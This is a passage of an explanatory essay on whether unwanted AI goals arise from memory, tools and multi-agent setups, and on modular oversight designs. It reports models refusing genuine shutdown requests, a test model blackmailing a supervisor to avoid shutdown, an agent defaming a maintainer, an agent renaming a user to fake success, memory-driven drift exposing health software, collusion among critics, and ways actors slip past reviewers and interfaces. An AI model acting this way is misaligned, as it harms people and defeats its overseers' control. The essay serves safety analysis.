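| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without a signature check on stop requests, refusing to stop may be sensible caution. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests, but it also ignored 31 of the 32 hidden ones. Gemini seems much more obedient, but a stranger could stop it by leaving a sentence in a file.

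Doubt about the source doesn't explain every failure. In the sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Models sometimes replied that the task came first or the work was nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because of its budget, it took the order as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". None of the named categories of reasons was a wish to continue existing. However, 8% to 17% of the failures went into a mixed category, and a stated reason may not be the real one.

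If a longer record of work made a model more attached to its task, refusals should become more common as the record grows. On SWE-bench, refusals rose from 0.3% near the start to 1.2% near the end. On Terminal-Bench, they peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. So there is no consistent sign that the loop makes a model attached to its task.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude 4 had access to fictional emails. From these it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had put both the shutdown threat and the blackmail material in the emails, and nothing in this account suggests that a goal developed in memory or among several agents. *The Law of Stop* notes that such dilemmas are stylised, that models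 often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody has measured how often this behaviour occurs in real use.

### When an agent loses its goal

Long tasks can also weaken an agent's goal. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simulated investment fund. The agent had instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. It then received news articles and emails in favour of the other goal, but no order to adopt it.

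The goal-drift score compared the agent with one that had faced no such pressure. If the unpressured agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares and the pressured one 60%, the score was 0.2. With a plain instruction to maximise profits, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them that profit was their only goal reduced the drift significantly. With that instruction, the best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

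Arike and colleagues also looked for early signs of intrinsification, in which a system starts to pursue an instrumental goal as an end in itself. This would be a direct way for a loop to create a goal. In some runs, the agent had to pursue profits for a while as a step towards reducing emissions, and then switch back. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. They also became more likely to copy patterns from their own records as the records grew, so they may have kept pursuing profits out of something more like habit than a new desire for profit.

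Newer models resist the original pressures much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test, and every model except the old GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. But when Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, they continued in the wrong direction and generally made the drift worse. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across all the variations.

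This matters to a warehouse company that installs a better language model and keeps the old one's records. The new model could pass every test when tested alone, then continue the old model's mistakes once it receives those records. The same model with the same goal behaved well until it received the old record, so receiving the record caused the change. But the competing goal came from the emails and news articles, and the record only passed this unwanted goal from one model to another.

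An agent that follows its goal less closely hasn't necessarily acquired another. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In commitment drift, the intention is missing from the text that the model receives later. In binding drift, the intention is still there, but the model loses track of what it refers to. Suppose the warehouse owner asks the assistant to hold an order until an inspection. With commitment drift, the assistant might forget to hold any order, and with binding drift it might hold the wrong one, but neither failure gives it a new goal.

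Menon and colleagues found that after a long temporary phase of reducing emissions, most models identified the profit goal and invested new money for profit, but failed to sell the environmental shares they already held. This looks more like a failure to carry out the profit goal fully than a change of goal, because a model devoted to reducing emissions would have kept buying environmental shares.

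### A preference that leaks

Some failures do arise from joining memory to tools. Long-term memory lets an agent learn what its user likes, and tools let it act. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that harmless facts about a person's private life could change an agent's decisions on unrelated professional tasks. In one example, the agent remembers that the user skims novels. When it later merges a large product catalogue, it chooses a "quick" check of the data instead of a "comprehensive" one.

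The experiment used 105 invented scenarios and eight models. It measured the share of important settings that changed for the worse compared with an agent that had no memories. With neutral memories, between 5% and 12% of the settings got worse, depending on the model. With memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift, between 38% and 83% did. These are worst-case figures, because Dabas and colleagues repeatedly revised the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible.

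Commercial-style memory software didn't remove the effect. It often dropped the context when it stored a preference, so a remark about cheap holidays could become a general instruction to save money. Dabas and colleagues also scanned 6,062 real tools and flagged 10% of them as vulnerable. They tested 50 of the flagged tools and induced drift in 42. One agent changed a code repository containing regulated health software from private to public.

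The loop of memory and tools passes the test of origin here, because only the memories changed while the prompt, the model and the tools stayed the same. Knowing that the agent prefers whatever is cheap and quick would also help us predict its choices in unrelated jobs, and the user never asked for this preference and wouldn't approve of it. In a weak sense, combination has produced an unwanted aim. But the preference is closer to a bias in filling in forms than to a will, since there is no sign that the agent would protect it, or look for another way to satisfy it if somebody removed the "quick" option.

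*DriftGuard* (2026) estimates how much each retrieved memory contributes to a possible drift while the agent is in use, which in effect automates part of the test of origin. It mainly addresses attackers, who can plant a memory through a web page or a single tool call. In such cases, the unwanted goal comes from a person other than the owner.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its work. Shambaugh helps to maintain matplotlib, a very widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. As he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent, called MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to the library's code. He rejected it because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. The agent then researched his record and published a post that accused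 him of prejudice and insecurity. It later apologised and continued to propose changes to other projects.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. An OpenClaw agent's personality is described in a file called SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session and may edit. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that MJ Rathbun's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. The operator's later messages were mostly very short, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

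Shambaugh published his own odds for what had happened:

| Explanation | Odds | Origin of the unwanted end |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted alone, following a file that was mostly the operator's work or that the agent had edited itself | 75% | The prompt, or the loop of memory and tools |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The prompt |
| A human pretended to be an agent | 5% | A person |

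The file contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Your a scientific programming God!" The spelling mistake suggests a human author. However, other lines read like AI writing, the standard version of the file invites the agent to update it, and the operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote some of the file and the agent changed or added some. He doesn't divide the 75% between the two, so 75% is an upper limit on the chance that the loop created the aim, and his mixed explanation suggests a lower figure.

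Training probably played a part too. The file contains nothing about investigating a critic's motives, but language models have learned from a lot of writing by people with grievances. The operator switched between models from several companies, so the fault may not belong to any one of them.

Whatever its origin, the hostile aim doesn't seem to have lasted. The agent apologised within the same 59-hour stretch of activity and attacked nobody else. Its assigned task was to get its fixes accepted, and shaming Shambaugh, who had refused one, could serve that task. The aim looks like a brief and badly chosen instrumental goal, though the harm to him was real. Dated copies of every version of SOUL.md might have settled how much the agent had contributed to its own instructions. Builders who let an agent edit such a file could easily keep them.

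### Groups of agents

When several agents work together, an unwanted goal might belong to the group rather than to any one agent. Hammond and colleagues illustrate emergent abilities by imagining separate systems that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals. Once connected, these could form an automated process that designs dangerous compounds. The researchers also describe an experiment in which an attacker supplied the goal, which was to produce vulnerable code. Neither of two models wrote such code more than 3% of the time when asked, but the attacker succeeded 43% of the time by dividing the work between a capable but cautious model and a weaker, more willing one.

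Hammond and colleagues gave an example of an emergent goal involving a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot has instructions only to increase user engagement or to filter out content that people dislike. Together, the bots might subtly but systematically shift users' political views. They offered this only as a possibility. They knew of no real case of collective agency that posed an obvious risk, and emergent agency was the only topic in their report without a case study.

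Even if the bots did shift people's views, that might be a side effect of seeking engagement. Suppose they push users towards extreme opinions when extreme posts get more clicks, and then tastes change so that moderate posts get more. If the bots begin to promote moderate posts, their goal was engagement. If they find new ways to spread extreme opinions even though this gets fewer clicks, the group has a political goal that nobody gave it. An observer who only sees the bots before tastes change can't tell which goal they have.

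A goal that a model pursues only around other models may still come from its training or its prompt. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on documents about tricks for manipulating language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would receive the highest possible score. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when it expected another model to do the scoring, and never when it expected a human. The other model provided an opportunity for manipulation, but the model had learned the technique in training, and the prompt had given it the goal of a high score. In a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026), models acted to preserve one another more often when they knew that other models existed. The researchers thought this might reflect patterns learned from human data.

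A member's own role can also get in the way of the group's task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes verifiers that reject answers which already meet the requirements, because each verifier gives too much weight to its own job of approving only what is beyond doubt. In the warehouse, such a verifier could repeatedly send back a good delivery plan for correction. The delay would come from the role the verifier was given, even though it would look as if the system didn't want to finish.

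#### A guessing game

Some of the best evidence of real coordination comes from a simple game in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025). Groups of language models had to make guesses that added up to a hidden number. The agents couldn't communicate or see one another's guesses, and they didn't know the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

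Suppose the number is 47 and there are ten agents. If they all guess 5, the total of 50 is too high, and if they all then drop to 4, the total of 40 is too low. Identical agents could alternate like this forever. To reach 47, they have to guess differently, for example with seven guessing 5 and three guessing 4, but they have no way to agree on who guesses what.

One of Riedl's measures of whether a group is more than the sum of its members is

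S = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(Xₙ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁)]

Here Vₜ is the group's total error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess in that round, measured against an equal share of the target. I(A ; B) is the mutual information of A and B, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If S is positive, the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the sum of what each agent's guess provides separately.

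Groups of ten showed signs of such emergence under all three kinds of prompt, but the prompt determined whether it was useful. When agents had instructions only for the game, their behaviour was linked over time but poorly coordinated. When each agent was given a personality, the agents differed in stable ways, with some regularly guessing low. These differences complemented one another in a way that served the task only when the agents were also told to think about what the others might do. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated, goal-directed group.

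A group of language models can organise itself in ways that nobody specified in detail. But every agent's instructions included the goal of matching the number, and the useful form of coordination appeared because a person had changed the prompt. The experiment supports the claim that combining models adds abilities, but it gives no example of a goal that nobody assigned.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a general standard for claims of emergence. They divide the information that parts carry about an outcome into unique information, which only one part has; redundant information, which several parts share; and synergistic information, which is available only from the parts taken together. They would call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the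 task. Researchers could then test claims of emergence that they have so far mostly made informally.

The standard makes emergence easier to measure, but even a trivial system can meet it. Many staircases have a lamp with one switch at the top and another at the bottom. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, knowing the position of one tells you nothing about whether the lamp is on, but knowing both tells you for certain. All the information is synergistic, yet the lamp and its switches have no goals.

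Riedl and Rosas also argue that synergy requires parts that differ, or that behave differently in different contexts, because perfectly synchronised copies can't complement each other. A company that runs fifty copies of one model in its warehouse controls their roles and information, and would have to vary one or the other to gain much from having so many copies.

#### Groups as agents

We often explain what a company or committee does by referring to the group's own aims, even though it is made up of people. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that groups of AI agents might also have motives of their own. They base this on a comparison with corporations, drawing on Christian List and Philip Pettit's philosophical work on group agency. AI agents may even form such groups more easily than people do, because they can exchange information very quickly and one coordinator can deal with every member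 directly.

A simple vote shows how a group's judgment can differ from its members'. Suppose the warehouse has three purchasing agents and a rule that it orders a product if stock is low and there is money in the budget:

| | Is stock low? | Is there money? | Should we order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

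If the system takes a vote on each of the first two questions and then applies the rule, it places an order that two of the three agents oppose. No agent has malfunctioned, and someone who asked the agents about the order would predict the wrong result. But the builder chose the voting procedure, and anyone who knows it can predict the order without assuming that the group wants anything. The case shows that a group can reach its own conclusions, but not that it has its own motives.

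Tomašev and colleagues say their account is about large future networks. Most of the signs they propose for recognizing that a network has reached general intelligence are signs of ability, such as regularly solving problems that no member can solve alone. A network could show all of these while doing only what its customers asked.

Miehling and colleagues judge how much of an agent a system is by whether it can choose actions that serve an objective, has a model of what those actions lead to, and can adapt when that model changes. They think a language model on its own has learned only which things tend to occur together. But when it is connected to tools and other agents, it can act and observe the results. An AI warehouse assistant might notice that discounts and high sales occur together, then try a discount one week and not the next to learn whether the discount caused the higher sales.

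This process makes the system better at choosing means to its goal, and a system free to choose its means can be dangerous even without new goals. Miehling and colleagues mention an agent in a simulated workplace that couldn't find a particular user, so it renamed another user to match and treated the problem as solved. The agent was still pursuing its original goal, but it had found a new way to satisfy the wording.

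Sceptics can therefore reply that calling a group an agent usually adds nothing to your predictions if you already know each member's instructions, the order in which they work and the rule that combines their answers. In the simulation of voting countries, when a random citizen decided for everyone, treating the country as one agent gave worse predictions than assuming no change. Having many parts is also not enough reason to explain a system's behaviour as a bargain between them. A person's memory and eyesight have different jobs, but it would be odd to explain what someone does as a bargain between the two.

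The reply is less convincing for very large groups. Nobody can read the instructions and follow the messages of ten thousand agents, just as nobody in 1971 could predict a good chess program's moves by working through its code, so the only practical description might be of the group as a whole. Researchers use the term hierarchical agency when both a group and its members are agents. The group can be much less capable than any of its members, as a village chess club is, and still have aims of its own.

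To test whether a group of agents has a goal of its own, researchers could run the group for several months, swap in new models with empty memories one at a time, and change the surroundings so that the group's usual methods stopped working. If the group kept finding new ways to reach the same end, and that end was in nobody's instructions and in none of the models when tested alone, the result would be evidence against the sceptics' view.

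## Can separate modules for goals and approval keep people in charge?

Taking a group of agents apart to look for an unwanted goal could take months, and the group might do harm in the meantime. Defenders of modular design would rather know the group's goal in advance. Some propose putting that goal in its own module, where builders can read and change it. Others would require a separate module or a person to approve every action beforehand.

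### A module for the motivation

Stuart Armstrong's post *Intelligence modules*, from about 2015, describes the simplest version of this idea, which he credits to Drexler. Builders would divide an AI into labelled parts for motivation, estimating probabilities, modelling the outside world, and processing language. The motivation module would set the system's goals, and the others would supply what the system needs to reach them. The owner of the warehouse could learn what the assistant was for by looking at the motivation module alone. People could also use a valuable part, such as the probability estimator, without the motivation.

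According to Armstrong, the main threat is that a module contains more than its label describes. A language module might turn out to be a general intelligence motivated to understand language. A planner or predictor could also have acquired a goal in training. The motivation module would then display the owner's goal accurately while another part worked towards something else.

Armstrong lists about a dozen possible safeguards. One is to require modules that are hard to convert to other uses. A general intelligence that wants to understand language becomes a model-builder as soon as somebody changes its motive, whereas a mere parser would need a lot of rewriting. Another, which was Drexler's main idea, is to make each module the shortest program that can do its job, which should leave no room for spare abilities or hidden plans.

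But the shortest program for a hard job may be one that can learn anything. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) uses the same requirement to produce general learners. One AI would rewrite another to make it as small as possible while keeping its ability to learn a wide range of subjects, which would strip out its knowledge. A learner can't guess the vocabulary of Chinese, and it also can't plan how to act on the outside world without particular facts about that world. People would then teach each copy of the learner one speciality, such as aircraft design, and leave out language and politics.

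This might work for a theorem prover. But today's developers do the opposite, training a model on an enormous amount of text before adapting it to a job. A warehouse company that removed all that knowledge would lose most of what it had paid for.

Armstrong also suggests imagining each module connected to modules from other AIs, which might have different motivations. The warehouse company could try something similar in a simulation by changing the goal to emptying the shelves. If the planner still tended to fill them, it would have an aim of its own. If it emptied them, the company would learn less, since a reward-seeker might do the same. Even an obedient planner can produce instrumental goals that the motivation module doesn't contain. The parcel system's scorer contained nothing about staying switched on, so nobody could have found the plan to disable the switch by reading the scorer.

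### A built-in cost

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposed a more detailed design in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) describes its modules:

| Module | Job |
|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world |
| Actor | Proposes sequences of actions |
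| World model | Predicts the states that those actions would lead to |
| Cost | Rates how bad each state is |
| Short-term memory | Stores states together with their costs |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to the current task |

The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to a robot, and training can't change it. The critic learns to predict how much intrinsic cost lies ahead. In simplified form, the system looks for the actions that minimise

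C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ), where C(s) = intrinsic cost of s + critic's prediction for s

Here s₁ to sₙ are the states that the world model predicts. The design closely resembles the parcel-delivery loop, except that it minimizes a cost instead of maximizing a score.

In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, LeCun describes the intrinsic cost as where "basic behavioral drives and intrinsic motivations reside". He has long argued that intelligence by itself gives a machine no drive to dominate, so on his view a system built this way would lack one unless somebody put it in. He makes the intrinsic cost unchangeable so that the system can't drift towards bad behaviour.

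In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that nobody knows what to write in the cost module. He starts with hunger, pain and curiosity, three ingredients that LeCun suggests. If a low battery counts as hunger, a robot that expects people not to recharge it has a reason to sweet-talk them or to find a power supply that doesn't depend on their permission. It has this reason even if nobody wrote a desire for power into the module. Leaving out the three ingredients wouldn't solve the problem, because the system may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates similar incentives.

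LeCun also suggests including social factors, such as a lower cost when people nearby are happy. Byrnes imagines developers building this by training a network on people's ratings of video clips for joy, praise and pain, then freezing it and installing it in the cost module. The network may be wrong about scenes unlike the clips, and the critic may be wrong about plans unlike anything the robot has tried. The search for low-cost plans makes both problems worse because it tends to find the cases where the ratings are wrong. In one of Byrnes's examples, the robot edits films of happy people until strange textures cause the network to give an extremely good rating. The robot then has a reason to stop people from switching the film off.

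Byrnes admits that he is guessing at what LeCun meant by a few vague phrases. A reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the architecture that might meet Byrnes's objections. But LeCun's paper fixes the cost permanently, ruling out external modifications as well as learning, so an owner who found a mistake would have to replace the module. A robot that foresaw the replacement could have a reason to prevent it, since the robot with the new module would no longer keep the old cost down.

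LeCun has kept to his approach of "objective-driven AI". TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes him as writing in August 2025 that developers should "hardwire the architecture of AI systems" so that they can pursue only the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. He considered submission to humans and empathy the most important guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* adds some of his simpler ones, such as not swinging a robot's arm near people, especially while it is holding a kitchen knife. AMI Labs, the company he has since founded, also promises systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails".

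In a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, LeCun said that almost no current agents could predict the results of their actions, and that this might be dangerous (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). By October he had "zero concerns" about a series of incidents with AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", he said, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have confined them (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Later that month he said in Seoul that better architecture and safety engineering could control such risks (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*, 2026, a Chinese news report).

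If the agents did exactly what people asked and still broke into another company, people had asked for the wrong thing or left out a limit. That is very close to Byrnes's point. LeCun is right that a system with a world model can reject an action because of its likely results. But the parcel system disabled its switch only because it could predict what the switch would do. Better prediction makes a cost function more effective whether it is written well or badly.

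### A module that can only refuse

It may be easier to recognise an unacceptable action than to write down a complete goal. The discussion under *Why Instrumental Goals are not a big AI Safety Problem* describes a system with three parts, two of which came up earlier. The actor is a network that chooses a robot's actions, and the reviewer is a second network that must approve each action before the robot takes it. Developers train the reviewer to reject any action that would disable the robot's off switch.

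The claimed benefit is that the reviewer needs very little power. It can block the actor's actions but can't act itself, so even a bad reviewer could do little more than obstruct the actor. This holds only where stopping is safe. A forklift can usually stop safely in an empty aisle, but not always while it is lowering a pallet above somebody's head.

One reader objected that the reviewer has to understand the world at least as well as the actor does, because it must predict the results of a series of actions. Otherwise, the reviewer might judge the off switch accessible when it no longer works. The people who train the reviewer could make the same mistake when they judge its examples. The reply was that even a reviewer less intelligent than a person would be valuable, because it could check every action in real time.

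That is a good reply if the actor's harmful proposals are occasional accidents. It is weaker if the actor keeps searching. Suppose the reviewer wrongly allows 1% of harmful plans, and the actor responds to each refusal with another harmful plan. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 plans gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A builder could reduce this risk by having the system stop and call a person after a few refusals.

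Running two networks also takes roughly twice as much computing, which the design's proposer thought was manageable and probably reducible. A harder problem is that the reviewer may make the system worse at its job, because the actor trains without it. If the actor learns to rely on actions that the reviewer forbids, it may work badly once they are blocked. Training the two together would help, but the actor could also learn to find whatever the reviewer misses. One compromise would be to train the actor with one reviewer and deploy it with another that enforces the same rule. The actor would then learn the rule without learning the second reviewer's particular weaknesses, though the two reviewers might share some.

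Ordinary software has simpler safeguards that work without understanding the actor's plans. One example in the post is a program that shuts itself down if it hasn't received a signal from a central computer for a few seconds, so people can turn it off by cutting the connection. But this safeguard can't distinguish a good delivery plan from a bad one, so it would supplement a reviewer rather than replace it.

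### A predictor as the guard

A reviewer that has goals might approve whatever serves them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes to avoid this with Scientist AI, a system that only explains and predicts. One part is a world model that generates theories to explain data, and the other answers questions by estimating probabilities. Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for another AI by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the probability exceeds a limit that people have chosen.

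The guardrail also has to deal with ambiguous rules. Bengio and colleagues propose to block an action a if, for any plausible interpretation i of the safety rule,

P(a violates the rule | interpretation i) > limit

Suppose the warehouse assistant is about to send customers an advertisement, and the rule forbids misleading them. The chance of a violation is 0.1% on a lenient interpretation and 4% on a strict one. The guardrail uses the higher figure, so with a limit of 1% it blocks the advertisement. If it used an average with 90% weight on the lenient interpretation, the risk would be 0.49% and it would allow the advertisement. Using the higher figure protects better against loopholes, but it also blocks more harmless actions.

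To keep the AI's forecasts from influencing events, Bengio and colleagues would treat it much like a counterfactual oracle and ask what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect. They would also train it towards an objective with a single best solution, so that more computing power should bring it closer to the right probabilities. It should therefore become safer as it becomes more capable, whereas the usual worry is that more capable AI agents are more dangerous. However, it is guaranteed to reach the right probabilities only in the limit of unlimited computing power, and a real system would have to use approximations.

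Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could also turn the predictor into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, telling it the result, and asking again. This is the parcel-delivery loop with a much better predictor. Bengio and colleagues would rely on further guardrails, security and law to prevent this. So even if a predictor without goals is a sound component, the product built around it can still be unsafe.

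### People choose the plan

*The Resource Frame* describes Drexler's structured agency architecture, which puts people between planning and action. AI models write several plans, and other models analyse them from different points of view. People choose a plan or ask for changes. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan's tasks, each with limited authority and resources, while others assess the results. Drexler thinks that greater intelligence is an advantage in every role, because the architecture limits what a system may do, not how capable it is.

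Drexler has also called this kind of division an open agency. The researcher David Dalrymple has proposed a related design, the open agency architecture, which adds a formal model of the world so that software can check a plan against written requirements before anyone acts on it. The requirements are again hard to write. Bengio and colleagues point out that proving a system meets a safety specification helps only as far as the specification is complete.

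The people in charge choose only from the plans they see. Suppose the planner considers 10,000 plans and shows the manager three. Choosing one of 10,000 plans takes about 13.3 bits of information (log₂ 10,000), and choosing one of three takes about 1.6. By this rough measure, the manager has made only 12% of the choice. If all three plans depend on the same unreliable supplier, the manager may not realise there was an alternative.

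Drexler would respond by adding more AI systems: competing planners, critics, and models of human approval. In his 2019 report, he proposes training the approval models on news, fiction, court records and other accounts of people's reactions to events. Such a model could reject a plan whose intended result most people would hate. It could also flag a plan for human advice when concern was likely but approval was uncertain, so the manager wouldn't have to read everything. But an approval model predicts people's reactions to a result, not the result itself, so it could approve a plan with harmful side effects that nobody foresaw.

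*The Resource Frame* promises "risk reduction, not elimination" and doesn't work out how the arrangement would handle particular failures. The arrangement also depends on people continuing to make the choice, but the time this takes gives owners a reason to stop.

### Would the modules collude?

Critics and reviewers can't protect anyone if they cooperate with the modules they are supposed to check. Bengio and colleagues think that a narrow AI with no expertise in persuasion or hacking could not escape human control alone, even if it was superhuman at its own job. But several narrow systems might combine complementary skills if they were agents with a goal of self-preservation. Nobody would have to program them to collude, because cooperating would be the rational choice if it let them achieve their goals more easily at people's expense.

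Drexler's 2019 report makes a similarly pessimistic assumption, that any of the components might try to deceive people, but argues that a group of them can still give trustworthy answers. Builders can use varied, fixed systems that keep no memory of earlier cases. They can also use many critics and let any one of them expose a bad answer, since some deceptions fail if even one participant refuses to go along.

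If each of ten critics independently had a 50% chance of joining a deception, all ten would join in about one case in a thousand, but if they were copies that always decided alike, all ten would join in half of all cases. However, if every critic had a veto and each independently rejected 5% of good plans by mistake, only about 60% of good plans would get past all ten.

Drexler also responds to people who expect superintelligent systems to infer one another's existence without any contact, recognise their common interest and collude. He argues that systems this clever would also infer that there were critics unlike themselves, and would see that deception was risky. This is convincing only if the critics really are different. Bengio and colleagues consider collusion particularly likely among copies of the same system, which may have the same goals.

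The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different systems. Drexler describes question-answering systems in an architecture designed to prevent collusion. Bengio and colleagues are concerned with self-preserving agents, which companies might deploy by the billion. The warehouse assistant could fit either description. It would be close to Drexler's case if it had varied, fixed critics that saw only one problem at a time. Using one model for every role, with a shared memory and nightly retraining, would remove most of the conditions he relies on.

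### Ways round the interfaces

All these designs work only if information and influence pass through the declared interfaces. The same condition applies to assume-guarantee contracts, and LeCun's leaky sandboxes are an example of its failure. In the warehouse, each design could fail without any module breaking its own rules:

| Design | What people rely on | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation module | The planner gets its goals only from this module | The planner treats a sentence in a supplier's email as an instruction |
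| Built-in cost | The cost reflects everything that matters | A plan exhausts the drivers, but no sensor records it |
| Refusing module or predictor | It sees every action before it happens | The actor saves a note that another program later carries out |
| People choosing plans | Nothing happens before they choose | The planner reserves goods while it is still comparing plans |

Builders can close some of these routes by narrowing the interfaces between modules. In his 2015 report, Drexler suggests that specialist modules exchange only mathematical expressions, engineering specifications and similar formats. A message limited to product codes and quantities can't contain much of an argument. He also warns that safe components might combine into a risky system, so builders would still have to study the whole system.

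Language models make it harder to keep interfaces narrow, because they usually communicate in ordinary text, which can carry a fact, an order or flattery. The warehouse company could easily limit what the planner sends the tool-runner to product codes, quantities and dates. But the manager who has to approve the plan will want to know the reasons for it, and the planner will have to give them in sentences.
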